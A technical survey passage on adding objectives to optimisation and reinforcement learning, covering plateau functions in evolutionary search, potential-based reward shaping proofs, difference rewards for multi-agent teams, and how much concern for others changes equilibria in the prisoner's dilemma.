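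If the added objective is the number of zeros, the order along the path is reversed, with 1000 dominating 1100 and 1100 dominating 1110. The search can then replace a string on the path only with one further from the goal. It quickly finds 0000, but to reach the all-ones string it has to flip at least about n/3 bits in a single step. This has a probability on the order of n^(−n/3), which is about 1 in 590 trillion for n = 30. The search therefore takes exponential time with high probability.

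The all-ones string is still Pareto-optimal, since nothing beats its true score, but the search almost never gets there. (Brockhoff and colleagues count only 0000 and 1111 as Pareto-optimal here. They overlook 1000, whose scores of 5 and 3 neither of the others dominates, though this doesn't affect the theorem.)

### Two hard problems that are easier together

The number of ones is a very helpful extra objective, because a search for ones alone would find the answer quickly. Brockhoff and colleagues therefore also paired the plateau function with its mirror image, in which zeros and ones swap roles. The mirror function's path runs through 0111, 0011 and 0001 to 0000. A search on either function alone takes Θ(n³) steps, but a search on both finds both best strings in O(n² log n).

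The speed-up occurs because each function has a slope where the other is flat. On the path to 1111, the mirror function's score is the number of ones, so it rises as the search approaches 1111. Once the search has a string on each path, it keeps at most two strings and needs on the order of n steps for each move forward, or n² in all. Reaching the paths accounts for most of the time bound.

Brockhoff and colleagues also considered a balanced form of mutation that flips, on average, as many ones as zeros. It makes the plateau function far harder by itself, but not when the search has a useful second objective:

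| Objectives | Standard mutation | Balanced mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau alone | Θ(n³) | At least $2^{\Omega(n^{1/4})}$ with high probability |
| Plateau and number of ones | O(n² log n) | O(n²) |
| Plateau and number of zeros | Exponential with high probability | Exponential with high probability |
| Plateau and its mirror image | O(n² log n) | O(n²) |

An exponent of Ω(n^(1/4)) grows at least in proportion to the fourth root of n, so the time grows faster than any fixed power of n.

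Pairing objectives can also make search harder. *Theoretical Analyses of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms on Multimodal Objectives* (2020) describes a function designed by Friedrich, Hebbinghaus and Neumann in which two objectives are much harder to optimise together than either is alone. New strings produced from other Pareto-optimal solutions can keep resetting the random walk on the plateau.

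All these functions are artificial, though Brockhoff and colleagues point out that similar plateaus occur in standard problems such as maximum matching, which asks for as many non-overlapping pairs as possible in a network. An earlier proof by Scharnow and colleagues dealt with a practical problem, finding the shortest paths from one point in a network to all others. Treating it as multi-objective gave an expected time of O(n³), while the single-objective version could leave the search with nothing to guide it. Jensen notes that this advantage depends on giving missing connections an infinite length. With a large finite length, the single-objective search is just as fast. A designer should therefore check whether improving the true objective would be enough before adding another.

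### Sliding out of a local optimum

For continuous problems, a local search usually follows the gradient, the direction of steepest change, and stops at a local optimum, where the gradient is zero. Steinhoff, Kerschke and colleagues (2020), in *Multiobjectivization of Local Search*, added a second function to minimise, the squared distance to a point that they chose in advance. Its gradient is zero only at that point, so it can keep the search moving. Their algorithm takes steps of the form

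$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \sigma\,(g_1 + g_2)$$

where σ is the step size, and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at x of the true function f₁ and the added function f₂, each scaled to length 1. When the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the algorithm runs an ordinary local search on f₁ and records the local optimum that it finds. It then moves towards the chosen point until it crosses into the region around another local optimum, where it starts again. It stops at the chosen point and can return the best solution it passed on the way.

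Steinhoff and colleagues compared this method with Nelder–Mead, a standard local search, from six starting points on each of three two-dimensional functions. They measured what share of the gap between the starting value and the best possible value each method closed. On the Rastrigin function, the new method closed 75.4% on average and Nelder–Mead closed 10.9%. The figures were 87.6% and 66.0% on a function with 101 peaks, and 94.3% and 90.9% on one with 21 peaks.

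The comparison favours the new method, because Nelder–Mead ran once from each starting point and stopped at a local optimum, while the new method could visit many. A fairer test would restart Nelder–Mead until it had used as many evaluations. The added function also contains no information about where the best solution is. On the Rastrigin function, the path happened to pass through the best solution from two of the six starting points. Aspar, Steinhoff and colleagues (2022) studied how sensitive the method is to the added function and the starting point in a follow-up, *The objective that freed me*. They also used Nelder–Mead as the method's local search, and found that this could perform significantly better than Nelder–Mead alone.

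### Learning which objective to follow

Jensen switched helpers on a fixed timetable and suggested that an algorithm might choose them during the search. In *Unlearning Works Better Than You Think*, Bendahi, Fradin and Lerasle (2025) proved a result for a search that uses reinforcement learning to make this choice. The true objective, called Jump, is the number of ones in a string, except on two plateaus, where it is 0. For strings of length n = 10 and a plateau parameter ℓ of 2, strings with up to 2 ones score 0, and so do strings with 8 or 9. A search on Jump alone gets stuck at 7 ones, because adding another lowers the score from 7 to 0.

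Two added objectives count the ones near each plateau and are 0 elsewhere. At every step, a learning agent picks one of the three objectives, and the search uses it to accept or reject a one-bit change. The agent receives a reward equal to any improvement in the chosen objective and a penalty if the search makes a move that leaves that objective unchanged.

The penalty is important because the agent observes only the Jump score, which is 0 on both plateaus, so it can't tell them apart. On the lower plateau, it learns to use the objective that counts ones there. On the upper plateau, that objective is always 0, so every move brings a penalty until the agent tries something else. Bendahi and colleagues call this unlearning. With unlearning, the expected time is Θ(n²/ℓ² + n log n), compared with the best earlier bound of O(n² log n/ℓ) for this kind of method. For n = 100 and ℓ = 10, ignoring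 constant factors, that is about 560 steps instead of 4,600.

However, the designers had already solved the hard part of the problem, because they knew where the plateaus were and built an objective to cross each one. The proof also requires an agent that gives most weight to immediate reward. A discount factor of at most 1/(n + 1) is sufficient, but this is below 0.01 for n = 100. *On the Runtime Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Hyper-Heuristics* (Oliveto, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved a related result, that a learning method can choose almost perfectly between two ways of mutating a string on a standard test function. That method chooses how to change the string and does not change the objective.

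### From strings to learning agents

A sparse reward is a kind of plateau. The simulated chefs who earned points only for delivering soup had nothing to guide them until they received bonuses for intermediate steps. The direction of the added objective therefore matters in learning too, even when the learner combines its objectives into one reward. If the basic algorithm scores each string by its true score plus 0.5 for every 1-bit, scores along the path rise towards the all-ones string, and the algorithm reaches it in O(n²) steps without keeping a set of strings.

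A bad added objective does more damage when it is summed with the original objective than when the two are kept separate. If the sum instead adds 0.5 for every zero, and n = 4, the string 1000 scores 6.5 and 1111 scores 6, so 1111 is no longer the best string. With separate objectives, the same mistake makes 1111 very hard to find, but a search that found it would keep it.

Escaping local optima through incomparable solutions carries over less well because it requires keeping several candidates. An evolutionary method can do that with a population of policies, but a single agent with one summed reward cannot keep both 0111 and 0011. An equally weighted sum of the two H-IFF objectives restores the original score and its local optimum. Watanabe and Sakakibara found that a genetic algorithm using a weighted sum of the true objective and its noisy copy always did worse than one using the true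 objective alone. Summing can also create plateaus. *Ray Interference* (2019) gives conditions under which a learner improving several parts of a summed objective at once stalls when it has mastered one part but barely started on another.

The proofs for the plateau functions also assume that a string always has the same score. The n² log n argument works because the search never loses the highest number of ones it has found. A learning agent estimates returns from a limited number of runs, so bad luck can make it discard a good policy. In a team, the true value of a policy also changes as the teammates learn. For example, waiting at a doorway is useful only while a teammate comes through it.

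Finally, one searcher controls the whole string in these proofs, whereas each member of a team controls only its own actions. Suppose one agent sets the first two bits of a four-bit string and earns a bonus for ones, while another sets the last two and earns a bonus for zeros. If the bonuses outweigh the shared score, the agents will settle on 1100, and neither will gain by changing its own bits, although 1111 has a higher shared score.

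## Proofs about shaped rewards

In the last example, a bonus for ones and a bonus for zeros left two agents stuck on 1100, although 1111 had the higher shared score. Potential-based shaping adds rewards that cannot change the best solution in this way, however large they are. An agent gets extra reward for reaching a state that the designer rates highly and loses it on leaving. Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel, except for an amount that is the same for every policy.

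### Why the extra reward cancels

The designer chooses a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the true reward. Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a loading bay in three moves, with γ = 0.9. The potential is 2 at the start, 5 in the first aisle, 8 in the second and 0 at the bay:

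| Move | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first aisle | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| First aisle to second | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 |
| Second aisle to bay | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 0.81 × (−8) = −6.48 |

The total is −2, the negative of the starting state's potential. If the robot goes through a corner with potential 1 instead of the first aisle, it earns −1.1, 6.2 and −8, which again total −2 after discounting.

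This happens because the potential of each state along the way enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the robot arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and with the same discount both times. Only the two ends remain:

$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

When the final potential is 0, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, Φ(s₀). The policies therefore keep their order, and the best ones stay the best. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the return falls by this amount on every individual path, so the result also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings.

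The condition on the final state is essential. Suppose the robot can finish at either of two bays after three moves, earning a true reward of 10 at bay A or 6 at bay B. Discounted to the start, these are worth 8.1 and 4.86. Giving bay B a potential of 10 adds 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 to the return of every run that ends there. The shaped returns are 6.1 for bay A and 10.15 for bay B, so the robot should now choose the worse bay.

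Giving every final state a potential of 0 prevents this. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) suggest a more robust method, which adds one last move to an artificial state with zero potential to cancel the leftover term. If a run can go on forever, the leftover term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If a time limit cuts the run short, a small part of the term remains. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tests, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, this part was at most about 4% of the largest potential.

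Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the single-agent result in 1999, after a badly designed bonus had taught a simulated cyclist to ride in circles. They also proved the converse, that no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment, though another form may be safe in a particular one.

Shaping can nevertheless make learning much faster. A simple learner keeps a table of Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action in each state. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a shaped learner whose table starts at zero makes the same choices as an unshaped learner whose table starts at Φ(s). The potential is in effect the designer's first guess at each state's value. If the guess equals the best achievable return from every state, the best action has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a lower one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.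 Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence does not hold for every learning method, and in particular not for those that use neural networks instead of tables.

### Several shaped copies of one objective

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-objectivization of reinforcement learning problems by reward shaping*, used this result to turn a problem with one objective into one with several. They copied the true reward R several times and added a different potential-based term to each copy:

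$$\mathbf{R} = (R+F_1,\; R+F_2,\; \dots,\; R+F_m)$$

They proved that this preserves the order of the policies. In particular, the Pareto-optimal policies of the new problem are exactly the optimal policies of the original.

The proof follows from the telescoping sum. If a policy has expected true return V, its list of returns is (V − Φ₁(s₀), …, V − Φₘ(s₀)). The lists of any two policies therefore differ in every entry by the difference between their true returns. A policy with a higher true return is better on every objective, and two policies with equal true returns have identical lists. For example, if three policies have true returns of 10, 8 and 5, and the two potentials at the start are 2 and −3, the lists are (8, 13), (6, 11) and (3, 8), and each dominates the next.

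This rules out one of the benefits from the previous section, where incomparable strings in the H-IFF problem let the search keep a worse string on its way to the best one. Shaped copies never make two policies incomparable once the learner knows their true returns, so any gain must come while its estimates are still wrong.

The gain also depends on how the learner combines the copies. With weights that add up to 1, a weighted sum gives

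$$\sum_i w_i(R+F_i) = R + \gamma\,\bar\Phi(s') - \bar\Phi(s), \qquad \bar\Phi = \sum_i w_i\Phi_i$$

which is the original problem with a single combined potential. Suppose a move raises one potential from 2 to 5 and lowers another from 4 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first extra reward is 2.5 and the second is −3.1. Their average is −0.3, exactly what a single potential that stays at 3 would give. The designer could have written that potential from the start, and the learner can no longer tell that the two hints disagreed. A combined potential may still be a better hint than either of its parts, but the benefit then comes from ordinary shaping. Any further gain from having several objectives requires keeping the signals apart.

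In *Reinforcement Learning on Multiple Correlated Signals*, Brys and Nowé (2014) call a weighted sum the "most naive approach" and describe adaptive objective selection as an alternative. The learner keeps a separate table of Q-values for each copy. Before each action, it follows the table it rates most likely to be right in the current state, based partly on how much the rewards behind each estimate have varied. One hint can therefore guide the agent in open space and another near a wall. The method needs no weights to put the signals on the same scale. Brys and Nowé report better performance in a pursuit game and in traffic control.

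Wiewiora's argument implies that these tables are like estimates of the same quantity that start from different initial values. With enough experience, they all rank the actions in the same order, so choosing the wrong table slows learning but doesn't change the goal. However, an estimate can be wrong even when rewards are steady, and one that favours a poor action can have high confidence because the agent has hardly tried the alternatives.

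Some other ways of combining the copies lose the guarantee. For example, if a learner multiplies the two shaped rewards at each step, the products don't cancel over a run. A move with a true reward of 0 and extra rewards of −1 and −2 gets a product of +2, so the agent gains from a move that both hints discourage.

### Objectives with the same best solutions

Brys and Nowé place shaped copies in a wider class, correlated multi-objective problems, whose Pareto-optimal solutions are so alike that one can "barely speak of trade-offs". More exactly, any solution that is optimal or nearly optimal for one objective must be so for all of them. The designer therefore cares only how quickly the agent finds one of these solutions, not which one it finds.

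Some problems belong to this class without any artificial objectives. Brys and Nowé's example is traffic control, where policies that reduce the average delay also let more cars through. However, the theorem covers only shaped copies of a reward, so researchers would have to measure the overlap between delay and throughput in each road network. A policy with the best throughput might still leave cars waiting on one side street.

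The definition covers only the best solutions, as Brys and Nowé acknowledge, so it does not determine whether an objective helps an agent that is far from them. Objectives also need not be correlated to speed up a search. Pairing the plateau function with its mirror image did so, even though their best strings are opposites. Correlated objectives have a practical advantage over such a pair because they leave the designer no trade-off to resolve.

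### Shaping several agents at once

In a team, each agent's best policy depends on the other agents' policies, so the relevant solutions are Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by switching policy alone. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria.

Give each agent i its own potential Φᵢ over the state of the whole environment. Shaping lowers agent i's return by Φᵢ(s₀) under every joint policy. At an equilibrium π*, for any alternative policy πᵢ of agent i,

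$$V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*) - \Phi_i(s_0) \;\ge\; V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*) - \Phi_i(s_0)$$

where π₋ᵢ* stands for the other agents' policies. The subtracted terms are equal, so the inequality holds with shaping exactly when it holds without it. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved this independently. They also extended the converse to games, showing that extra rewards of any other form can change the equilibria of some game.

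The agents can have different potentials, and some can have none. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the equilibria stay the same no matter how many agents receive shaping. Each potential must depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions, a condition that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* emphasises.

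In the divided kitchen described earlier, giving bonuses only to the chef who performed the rewarded step caused the other chef to stop passing ingredients. Suppose both chefs earned the true reward for each soup, and each bonus was instead the change in a potential, such as the number of onions in the pot. The cook would then lose the bonus when the soup left the pot. If cooperation was an equilibrium without the bonuses, it would remain one even if they all went to the cook.

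However, a team can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one it reaches. Suppose two robots each go to a left or a right door on their first move and lift a crate together on their second. Each receives 10 if they meet at the left door, 6 if they meet at the right door and 0 if they split up. Meeting at either door is an equilibrium, because a robot that switches doors alone gets nothing.

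If each robot now has a potential of 8 while it stands at the right door, and γ = 0.9, going right earns an extra 7.2 at once. The robot loses 8 on its next move, which is also 7.2 when discounted to the start. The two cancel, so meeting on the left is still better for both. But inexperienced robots may go right for the immediate reward, and once both do so, neither gains by trying the left door alone. A potential at the left door would push them towards the better equilibrium.

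The guarantee is therefore weaker for teams than for single agents. According to Mannion and colleagues, a poor potential can at most slow a single agent's learning, but it can lead a team to settle on a worse joint policy than it would have reached without shaping. Shaping doesn't change the best joint policy for a team with a shared reward, but the team may never reach it.

The theorem also means that potential-based shaping cannot make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium before shaping, so it remains the only one afterwards. Adding half of the other player's payoff to each player's reward produced cooperation in the earlier example, but that is not potential-based shaping.

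### When the true problem already has several objectives

The same subtraction applies when a problem has several real objectives. Mannion and colleagues gave each objective c its own potential, which lowers the return on that objective by Φ_c(s₀) for every policy. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policies dominate others, so the Pareto-optimal policies stay the same for one agent or many, although shaping may again change which one a team settles on.

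Mannion and colleagues tested the single-agent case in Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. More valuable treasures take longer to reach, and each corresponds to a Pareto-optimal policy. The submarine learned from a weighted sum of time and treasure, with 100 different settings of the weights. Learning was faster with a good potential and slower with one that drew the submarine away from all the treasures.

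The submarine ended with the same two policies with either potential or with none, one for the nearest treasure and one for the farthest. The other eight policies are also Pareto-optimal, but no weights give them the highest weighted sum. In a second version, with treasure values that made all ten reachable by a weighted sum, the submarine learned all ten with or without shaping. Shaping therefore did not make up for the limits of the weighted sum, although a good potential led the submarine to visit some of the missing policies during training.

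### Rewarding an agent for its own contribution

A potential requires the designer to know which states are promising. A difference reward instead requires a way to calculate what the team would have scored without an agent's contribution. If G is the team's score, aᵢ the agent's action, a₋ᵢ the other agents' actions and cᵢ a fixed default action, the difference reward is

$$D_i = G(a_i,a_{-i}) - G(c_i,a_{-i})$$

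The second term does not depend on what the agent actually did. For any two actions a and b, with the teammates' actions held fixed,

$$D_i(a) - D_i(b) = G(a,a_{-i}) - G(b,a_{-i})$$

so an action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. Suppose a warehouse team would move 12 pallets if one robot stood still. If the robot helps, the team moves 15 and the robot receives 3. If it blocks a doorway, the team moves 9 and the robot receives −3. The gap is 6 in both the team's score and the robot's reward. On a busier day when the robot's help raises the total from 37 to 40, it still receives 3, so its reward no longer varies with the amount of work the others did.

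This calculation can be simple when an agent affects only part of the system. In *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues give the example of tourists choosing between sections of a beach. The scores of all the other sections cancel, so a tourist's reward is the change they make to the score of their own section. A section with x tourists and a capacity of 3 scores xe^(−x/3). The third tourist to arrive raises the score from 1.03 to 1.10 and receives about 0.08, while a fourth lowers it to 1.05 and receives about −0.05.

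In the same 2018 paper, Mannion and colleagues extended an earlier proof for two-player games to any number of agents and objectives. Within any one state, difference rewards preserve the ranking of an agent's actions on each objective, so they also preserve Nash equilibria and Pareto relations. The proof compares only immediate rewards and assumes that each joint action has a deterministic outcome.

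Actions with delayed effects can break the alignment. Suppose a robot can carry one pallet now or repair a conveyor that will help its teammates on the next step. The teammates move 10 pallets per step without the repair and 15 with it. On the second step, the robot carries one pallet in either case. The default action is to stand still:

| First action | Team score, step 1 | Team score, step 2 | Difference rewards | Total team score | Total difference reward |
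|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 11 | 11 | 1, 1 | 22 | 2 |
| Repair | 10 | 16 | 0, 1 | 26 | 1 |

Compared with carrying, repairing raises the team's reward by 4 but lowers the robot's by 1. By the second step, the conveyor works whether or not the robot stands still, so the benefit of the repair appears in both terms and cancels. Comparing whole runs would fix this. If the robot had stood still on both steps, the team would have moved 20 pallets, so the robot would receive 6 for repairing and 2 for carrying. But the designer would need to simulate the entire run without the robot's contribution, including how its teammates would have behaved.

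The alignment also holds only while the teammates' actions stay fixed. If a crate needs two robots to lift it, a robot that tries alone receives 0, the same as for standing still, so having neither robot lift can remain an equilibrium.

The two methods use different knowledge, so a designer can combine them. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues did this in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a potential-based term to a difference reward preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards. The added term does not fix the conveyor problem, because the difference rewards have already changed the game there.

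### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve a potential as training goes on. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the extra reward for the move at step t is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The shaping reward must use the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived. In the three-move example, suppose the designer raises the first aisle's potential from 5 to 7 while the robot is on its way there. If the shaping reward uses 7 for both arrival and departure, the robot earns 4.3, 0.2 and −8, and the discounted total is still −2. If it uses 5 for arrival and 7 for departure, the first reward drops to 2.5 and the total falls to −3.8. Routes through that aisle then carry an unintended penalty of 1.8.

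The result applies to teams as well as single agents, and it has become more useful now that other AI models can supply the potential. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on it to keep improving a potential throughout training.

Bahrpeyma identifies two common situations in which the guarantee needs more care. Many learners store past moves and train on them again later. If they update only the arrival term of a stored move, the potentials no longer match and the sum does not cancel. Recalculating both terms with the current potential avoids that error, but the learner then faces a new shaped problem after every update. The optimal policies stay the same, but the theorem does not guarantee that learning will converge.

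In the other situation, the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its current value estimates. The proof then applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, so it does not guarantee that the optimal policies of the original task remain optimal.

Potentials that depend on actions as well as states need a further correction. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 8, and potentials of 5 and 1. The shaped values are 5 and 7, so the agent would choose the worse action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must add the potentials back before choosing, which restores 10 and 8. A 2015 method converts any extra reward into a changing, action-dependent potential. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later researchers showed that this method could change the optimal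 policy and proposed gradually reducing the extra reward to zero instead.

Newer methods allow a wider range of bonuses. Bahrpeyma describes one in which the agent can receive any bonus if later deductions cancel it by the end of the run. The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* corrects each bonus during training, using the learner's estimates to keep worse actions from ranking above better ones. Its guarantee depends on the learner eventually settling on stable policies.

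### The same goal, learned differently

An added objective with these guarantees leaves the goal unchanged, so it can help only by speeding up learning, leading agents to a better equilibrium, or bringing an imperfect learner closer to the true optimum. It can also do harm in the same ways, and even choices that make no difference in theory can affect that harm.

One such choice is to add a constant to every potential except those of final states, which stay at 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that such a shift can improve learning without changing the order of the policies. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stands still at a potential of −10 earns an extra 1 per step, while at +10 it loses 1 per step. Over an endless run at −10, the discounted bonuses for standing still add up to 10, the same total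 bonus the agent would receive for going to the goal, but after only a few steps a learner's estimates do not yet reflect this.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects in small grid worlds, using a neural-network learner that saw only the area around it. In one task, it had to find the single gap in a line of lava, and touching the lava ended the run. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance, which ignored the lava, was no better than no shaping.

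The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Potentials were negative everywhere except at final states, and lava was a final state. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned an extra reward of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Avoiding the lava was still optimal, because ending in lava and ending at the goal gave the same total extra reward over the whole run, but the agent had to step into lava to learn this.

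In a similar task with an ordinary wall and a smaller field of view, some agents got stuck in loops and never learned to reach the goal, even with the better potential, which follows the shortest open path. Shifting the potential did not prevent this. Mannion and colleagues' worst case, slower learning, therefore assumes that the learner eventually finds the optimal policy, which these agents did not.

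## Game-theoretic results on concern for others

An added objective that makes each agent value the others' payoffs can change a game's equilibria, which potential-based shaping cannot do. The amount of concern needed to change them depends on the payoffs, and in small games a few lines of arithmetic give the exact amount.

### How much concern is enough

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose each player maximises its own payoff plus λ times the other's:

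| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + λ |

Against a defector, cooperating is better once λ exceeds 1/4. Against a cooperator, defecting is more tempting, and 3 + 3λ reaches 5 only when λ is 2/3. The outcome therefore changes twice as λ rises:

| λ | Equilibrium | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |
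| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates, one defects | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| 2/3 or more | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |

In the middle range the game is a form of Chicken, in which each player would rather be the one who defects. It also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, each cooperating with probability (4λ − 1)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1/2 that probability is 2/3, and the total averages about 5.1.

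In the earlier example, a lone defector got 4, rather than the 5 it gets here. Both thresholds were 1/3, so there was no middle range and a λ of 1/2 produced cooperation. Here the same λ raises the total payoff from 2 to 5 but lowers the worst-off player's payoff from 1 to 0.

### When only one player cares

If only one player has the added objective, the other always defects. The concerned player cooperates once λ exceeds 1/4 and gets 0, while the selfish player gets 5. Increasing λ further doesn't change the outcome, because the selfish player still has no reason to cooperate. The sum of payoffs is much higher than under mutual defection, but the concerned player is worse off because of its concern.

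One-sided concern is a particular risk when different people design the agents. Suppose each designer wants a high payoff for their own agent and chooses between a selfish agent and one with λ = 0.7. Two selfish agents get 1 each, and two concerned agents get 3 each. If a selfish agent meets a concerned one, the selfish agent gets 5 and the concerned one gets 0. The designers therefore face the original prisoner's dilemma. A single designer who controls both agents avoids this problem.

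Giving away actual reward works differently from caring about another player's reward. Suppose the first player commits to giving the second 30% of its payoff and otherwise stays selfish. The first player still defects, but the second now cooperates, because it gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 by cooperating and 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 by defecting. After the transfer the players have 3.5 and 1.5, so both are better off than under mutual defection.

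*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that a player can profit from giving reward away in this sense. It studies contracts in which every player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two players, such a contract leads to the same choices as λ = (1 − s)/s, so in the game above each player can keep at most 60% of its reward. These contracts need a reward that players can transfer and value equally, and a way to enforce the agreement.

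### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same conflict by adding a multiple of total welfare to each player's payoff:

$$r_i(s) = p_i(s) + \alpha\,SW(s)$$

Here s is the players' joint choice of strategies, pᵢ is player i's payoff and SW is the sum of all payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible SW is an equilibrium. If only one outcome has the highest SW, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of a player's gain from abandoning that outcome to the resulting loss in SW.

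In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 5 − 3 = 2 and reduces the total by 6 − 5 = 1, so the level is 2. At α = 2, cooperating is worth 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and defecting 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. The total includes the player's own payoff, so its own payoff has a weight of 1 + α and the other's a weight of α. The ratio of the two is

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha} = \frac{2}{3}$$

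which is the threshold for cooperation found earlier.

Larger groups can need more or less concern for others, depending on how the benefits of cooperation spread. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the prisoner's dilemma for n players, a player who cooperates loses c and gives b to each of the others, and the level of concern needed is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, it falls from 1 for two players to 1/17 for ten, because each cooperative act helps more people. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund that grows by a fixed factor and is then split equally. If the factor is 2, the level rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.98 for a hundred. A contribution produces the same total benefit in both groups, but the contributor gets back a smaller share of it in the larger one.

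For some games, no finite α is enough. One example is a tragedy of the commons in which each player takes a share of a resource and earns that share multiplied by the fraction left over. With two players, the total payoff is highest when each takes a quarter. A player who then takes 0.01 more gains 0.0024 and lowers the total by 0.0001, a ratio of 24. For an extra 0.001 the ratio is 249, and it grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks.

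Sharing welfare cannot lead these players to the exact social optimum, as Apt and Schäfer conclude, but it can bring them close. Selfish players take two-thirds of the resource between them, for a total payoff of 0.222. With α = 1 they take four-sevenths and earn 0.245, which closes about four-fifths of the gap to the maximum of 0.25. A game can therefore have an infinite selfishness level even when sharing welfare recovers most of the lost payoff.

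A low selfishness level can also be misleading, because it requires only that one equilibrium be optimal. The two robots choosing between a left and a right door have a selfishness level of 0, but they can still get stuck at the worse door no matter how much they care about each other.

Willis and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring cooperation to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. They also show that the share of rewards players can keep under this standard depends on who shares with whom. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can either take 1 or give 3 to the next player. If everyone shares equally with both others, they can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. If each player shares only with the one who can give to them, they can keep up to 3/4. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates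 this share for games played over many steps by training agents. In a seven-player harvesting game, the estimate is about 0.3, twice what each agent would keep under a full team reward.

### Which measure of welfare to add

The sum is not the only welfare function that a designer could add to an agent's payoff. Apt and Schäfer leave others, such as the minimum, to future research, but the prisoner's dilemma is small enough to work out directly. The table gives the weight on each welfare function from which a player is willing to cooperate:

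| Welfare function added | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1/3 |
| Minimum | 2/3 | Never |
| Product | 2/9 | Never |

A player who cares about the minimum payoff will not cooperate with a defector, since doing so lowers the minimum from 1 to 0. A selfish opponent therefore cannot exploit such a player. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the weight on the minimum, so two such players may never start to cooperate. With a large enough weight on the sum of payoffs, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, but a selfish opponent can exploit a player with that weight.

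The product behaves like the minimum here only because a lone cooperator gets 0. If every payoff were 1 higher, the product would be 6 when only one player cooperates and 4 when both defect. A weight above 1/2 would then make a player cooperate with a defector. Adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change players' choices under the sum or the minimum, but it can under the product, so a designer who uses the product must choose the zero point of the payoff scale.

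The choice of welfare function affects whether a game counts as a social dilemma. Under the definition in the 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues, cooperating must always raise social welfare. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition if welfare is the sum of payoffs, but not if it is the lowest payoff.

### A weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

An added objective can also reward particular kinds of conduct instead of other agents' payoffs. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, give every agent an individual reward and an ethical reward. The ethical reward penalises breaches of a moral requirement and pays for praiseworthy actions. Each agent learns from

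$$R_i = R_i^{\text{individual}} + w\,R_i^{\text{ethical}}$$

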